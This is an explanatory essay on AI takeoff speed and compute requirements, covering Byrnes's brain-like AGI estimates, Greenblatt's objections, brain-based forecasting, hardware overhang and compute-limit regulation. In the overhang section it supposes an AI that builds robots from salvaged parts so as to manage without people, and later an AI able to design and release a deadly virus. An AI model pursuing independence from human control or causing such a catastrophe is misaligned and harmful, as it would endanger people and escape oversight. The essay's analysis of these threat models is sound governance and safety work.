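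Algorithms have improved both in single jumps and gradually. Merge sort replaced bubble sort in one step and left almost nothing to improve. Programs for mixed integer programming kept getting faster for two decades through many small changes. Language models fit either pattern, depending on how you count the gains. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes less than a tenfold improvement to changes in the core learning algorithm since 2018, which fits the first pattern. Others report much larger totals, which fit the second.

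In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes takes the first view much further than most. He doesn't think language models will ever reach human-level capability. He thinks the brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that an AI built on it would need extraordinarily little computation. His main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about a hundred million units with roughly the same layered structure. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome. With this same design, people have learned to farm, do physics and run companies, none of which they evolved to do.

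Byrnes estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for leading language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is 2 × 10²² FLOP. An RTX 4090 would need nearly eight years for that at its ordinary peak speed, or about eight months at low precision. The low-precision figure agrees with his remark that training on a single card might take many months. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s, data-centre chips that a small company can easily afford, and to finish in a couple of weeks.

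Byrnes's most unusual claim is that it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the point where the new approach first does something impressive to superintelligence, by which he means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Thirty person-years is ten people working for three years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's range doesn't include the research needed to make the approach impressive, which he expects to be most of the total.

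He gives several reasons for the difference. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early and then have trouble going beyond what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. It would be useless for a long time, but whatever got it to human understanding should also take it further. Developers could then enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. Once people understood the outline of the brain's method, they would also have about 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult for the details.

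One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes calls this a typical Paul Christiano argument and concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with so much money at stake. But he notes that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, may have an elegant proof even though nobody has found one despite a million-dollar prize.

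### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to have a weaker, less efficient version of any new approach before the full one, and to run it on the largest clusters available, probably in combination with language models. He therefore expects somebody to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

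He also doubts that an algorithm with a simple core would be quick to develop. You could explain the core of a modern language model in about thirty pages, but researchers still needed many years to get from the first such models to the current ones. Moving from an algorithm that needs a thousand times as much computation as a brain to one that needs about the same could take just as long.

Byrnes's own example gives some support to Greenblatt. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go. Greenblatt estimates that ten times more computation raised AlphaZero's skill by two to four standard deviations of skill among human Go players. Going from a skilled player to far above the best one would have taken 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the top of the human range.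 At that rate, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times more computation.

Another commenter argued that because evolution improves things by small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. There might be twenty parts, each hard to discover, and an AI with only some of them might be as capable as an unskilled worker or enormously expensive to run. A third person replied that the order matters. A modern steam engine developed gradually from cruder ones, but if you copy it piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

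Byrnes accepts that a partial version would work less well, but says it wouldn't impress anyone because language models can already do whatever it could do. He and Greenblatt also disagree about whether adding imitation would help. Byrnes thinks that a person who automatically repeated whatever they heard would learn less, since they would no longer stop and ask what it meant. Greenblatt thinks developers would find some way to benefit from human data, whether or not brains do. When Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, Greenblatt says the comparison weakens Byrnes's case, because it implies that language models would first do much of people's work and that the new approach would then overtake them on a vast cluster rather than on a computer in a basement.

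In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argues that people exaggerate how many small improvements language models needed, and that the models needed the ones they did because they depend on huge amounts of data and computation. He says a brain-like AI wouldn't share that dependence, so he stands by his estimate.

His reply depends on counting from the moment the new approach does something language models can't. As language models improve, that moment comes later and less work remains after it, but the total amount of work stays the same. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years could therefore be right even if the whole project took decades. If it is right, outsiders would get little warning, which is his main concern, but the estimate isn't evidence that anyone will finish soon.

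Greenblatt has the better case on the order of events, because developers with large clusters have every reason to use them, and a crude version of a method usually works before an efficient one. He disputes when a gaming card will be sufficient for a human-level mind and what will happen before then. But his own timeline includes a point at which the card is sufficient, so his objection doesn't count against running such a mind on a desktop machine.

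### Why a brain-sized computer doesn't give a date

Many forecasters have tried to predict human-level AI by estimating the brain's computation and working out when computers would match it. Yudkowsky attacks this method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In Yudkowsky's account, Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, though other versions of Moravec's estimate are ten times higher. Moravec extended a graph of computing power until it reached 10¹³, around 2010, so he expected human-level AI at about that time.

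He was nearly right about the hardware. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached the predicted speed in 2008. Human-level AI did not follow.

The Moravec of the dialogue defends his date by saying that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move it by only seven years or so. The arithmetic is right if computing power doubles every year, since seven doublings make a factor of 128. Yudkowsky's objection is that the date depends on three things, and Moravec had a graph for only one:

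1. How much computing power is available at each date.
2. How much people know about intelligence and algorithms at each date.
3. How much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge.

Building a mind might take much less computation than a brain uses if you knew exactly how to do it, but vastly more if you knew very little. Yudkowsky illustrates the resulting difficulty of forecasting with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, you couldn't use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

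Defenders of brain-based forecasts can reasonably treat the brain as a soft upper bound on the computing power a mind needs. Once computers are well past the brain's level, hardware is no longer a good reason to expect a long wait. The bound is soft because it assumes a builder who knows the brain's methods. If nobody learns them, computers can be far beyond the brain's level for decades without producing a mind. Byrnes's ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s came within reach of ordinary gamers in 2022.

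A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* offered a more careful version of the argument in 2025. They estimated that the computation in one human lifetime, which they put at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $200,000 then and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Many groups would then be able to test new learning algorithms repeatedly at full human scale, which nobody could do before. The commenter put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at about 20% even if progress in language models stalled. Another commenter was unconvinced, because neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's core algorithm without finding it. They also asked why a single lifetime should be the right comparison, when evolution had needed vastly more data to design the brain. The first commenter gave some weight to both comparisons but less to evolution, which seemed "insanely inefficient".

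In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes cites a median Metaculus forecast that running human-level AI five years after its first demonstration would require 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 3,000 times his upper estimate for the brain.

Byrnes found only one commenter there with a specific argument for such high numbers, the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre thought it would be surprising if evolution hadn't brought neurons to within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. Byrnes replied, much as DaemonicSigil did to Cannell, that moving a signal requires no irreversible computation. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times the basic unit of thermal energy, kT, and Byrnes doesn't believe the brain does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work for each one.

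The forecasters were predicting what people will build, and their test is much easier than Byrnes's von Neumann standard. Byrnes finds it plausible that an enormous language model could pass their test by brute force. Their forecast of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could therefore be right even if a graphics card would be enough in principle, as long as developers don't find the efficient method within those five years.

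### Chips that are already in the world

If a human-level mind can run on a small machine, the world already has a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computers exist to put a new algorithm into wide use at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner would be safer, partly because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes thinks it is far too late for that argument. He expects that by the time anyone develops human-level AI, the world's chips will be able to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

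He notes that even if his estimate of the computation needed were too low by a factor of ten, a customer in 2023 could rent eight A100 data-centre chips for under $10 an hour. If anyone could hire a mind as capable as John von Neumann's at that price, the world would be very different.

The amount of compute an AI needs to run also affects whether it could manage without people. Byrnes imagines an AI that controls a single robot in an otherwise empty world and uses it to build more robots from salvaged parts. The plan would fail if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end chips, because the AI couldn't build and power that many. But if one gaming graphics card per robot were enough, the AI could find plenty of existing cards to use.

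### What limits on hardware could control

Most proposals for regulating AI rely on training a leading model taking an enormous number of chips. Governments can find large data centres, count their chips, and require safety tests for any training run above a certain size. Eth and Davidson think such rules are a valuable start, but that rapid software progress would soon make them outdated. Regulators would also have to follow companies' research and test the most powerful systems companies use internally.

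Under Byrnes's assumptions, the rules would fail entirely. He expects that once people knew the new method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. Before that, researchers would be testing toy models and publishing the results, and he thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict this work that the possibility is hardly worth discussing. He mentions that the United States once tried to restrict the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and courts found the restriction unconstitutional.

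Even if only a few large companies could afford the training, Byrnes expects the finished model's parameters to leak eventually. Anyone with a suitable machine could then run it, or retrain it for another purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. Controls on training alone would delay the spread of a mind that runs on a desktop computer, but not for long.

A government could try to limit small computers too. The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* discusses how low the limit would have to be.

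| Machine | Speed | Memory | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a home computer | 25,000 FLOP/s | 64 kilobytes | almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer | 160 million FLOP/s | 8 MB | probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer | 13.5 billion FLOP/s | 4 GB | unknown |
| Watson, IBM's quiz-playing machine of 2011 | 80 trillion FLOP/s | 16 terabytes | probably dangerous |
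| One of the ten fastest supercomputers | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1,000 terabytes | almost certainly dangerous |

The argument for the first row is that a Commodore 64 has too little memory. An adult's vocabulary of about 20,000 words wouldn't fit in it without compression, even with no definitions, so the machine could hardly use language fluently. The argument for the second row is weaker. Late-1990s desktop computers were about as powerful as a Cray-1, and programmers have had decades to build a mind on a machine that powerful without succeeding. This shows only that nobody has found a way, and a few decades of failure are unsurprising on Yudkowsky's timescale of a century or more.

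People could also get around any limit by connecting many small machines, so the post suggests setting the legal limit to at most a thousandth of the level considered safe. If the safe level were the speed of a Cray-1, the legal limit would be at most 160,000 FLOP/s, about six times the speed of a Commodore 64. Governments are unlikely to ask their citizens to give up that much computing power, and the post itself calls even a gradual ban a hard choice.

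MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to enforce the cap, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The ban would include research into more efficient algorithms, because these would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold or 60-fold each year, depending on the method of analysis. If either rate continued for two years, a developer at the cap could match a model that now takes 256 or 3,600 times as much computation as the cap allows.

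That rate probably wouldn't continue under such an agreement, which would cut off the new methods and stronger models that developers rely on to catch up. Forethought argues that if many algorithms improve efficiency only at large scale, restricting research without restricting computation will probably fail, because developers would keep gaining efficiency just by training larger models. By the same reasoning, a cap on computation would slow software progress as well. All of this assumes that AI keeps developing as language models have. A small group with a brain-like algorithm and ten chips would need neither large training runs nor anyone else's model, so only the ban on research could stop it.

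### Would the largest operators stay ahead?

One reply to these worries is that an efficient algorithm helps everyone. If a gaming PC can run a human-level mind, a data centre can run a far more capable one, and its owners could use it to protect people from what a careless individual does with one at home.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of more efficient training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More people can afford any given level of ability, and the largest developers get more ability from the computation they already buy. Those developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before it spreads.

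Language models have mostly followed this pattern. DeepSeek, a smaller operator than Meta, completed the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, restricted chips made for the Chinese market. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at large scale, so a company with more chips would gain even more from copying them.

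Byrnes accepts that bigger machines will run smarter AI, but argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that some dangers depend on absolute capability. An AI that can design and release a deadly new virus is dangerous even if a better AI exists elsewhere, because the better AI's owners may not use it to protect people. He compares this with experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work to ban such research, but most aren't trying, some have tried and failed, and a few support it. He thinks an AI would need roughly von Neumann's level of scientific ability to plan and carry out a catastrophe of this kind.

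He also doubts that the first human-level AI has to appear on one of the largest clusters. Researchers do far more experiments on small machines than on large ones. If a start-up or university group found an algorithm that improved much faster with added computation, the group might develop it to human level on its existing machines before anyone was willing to pay for a giant cluster.

A lead in computation protects people against some threats more than others. A large operator's AI could find and repair flaws in widely used software before a weaker AI found them. But defending against a new virus takes vaccines, factories and the cooperation of millions of people, and more computation speeds up only part of that work.
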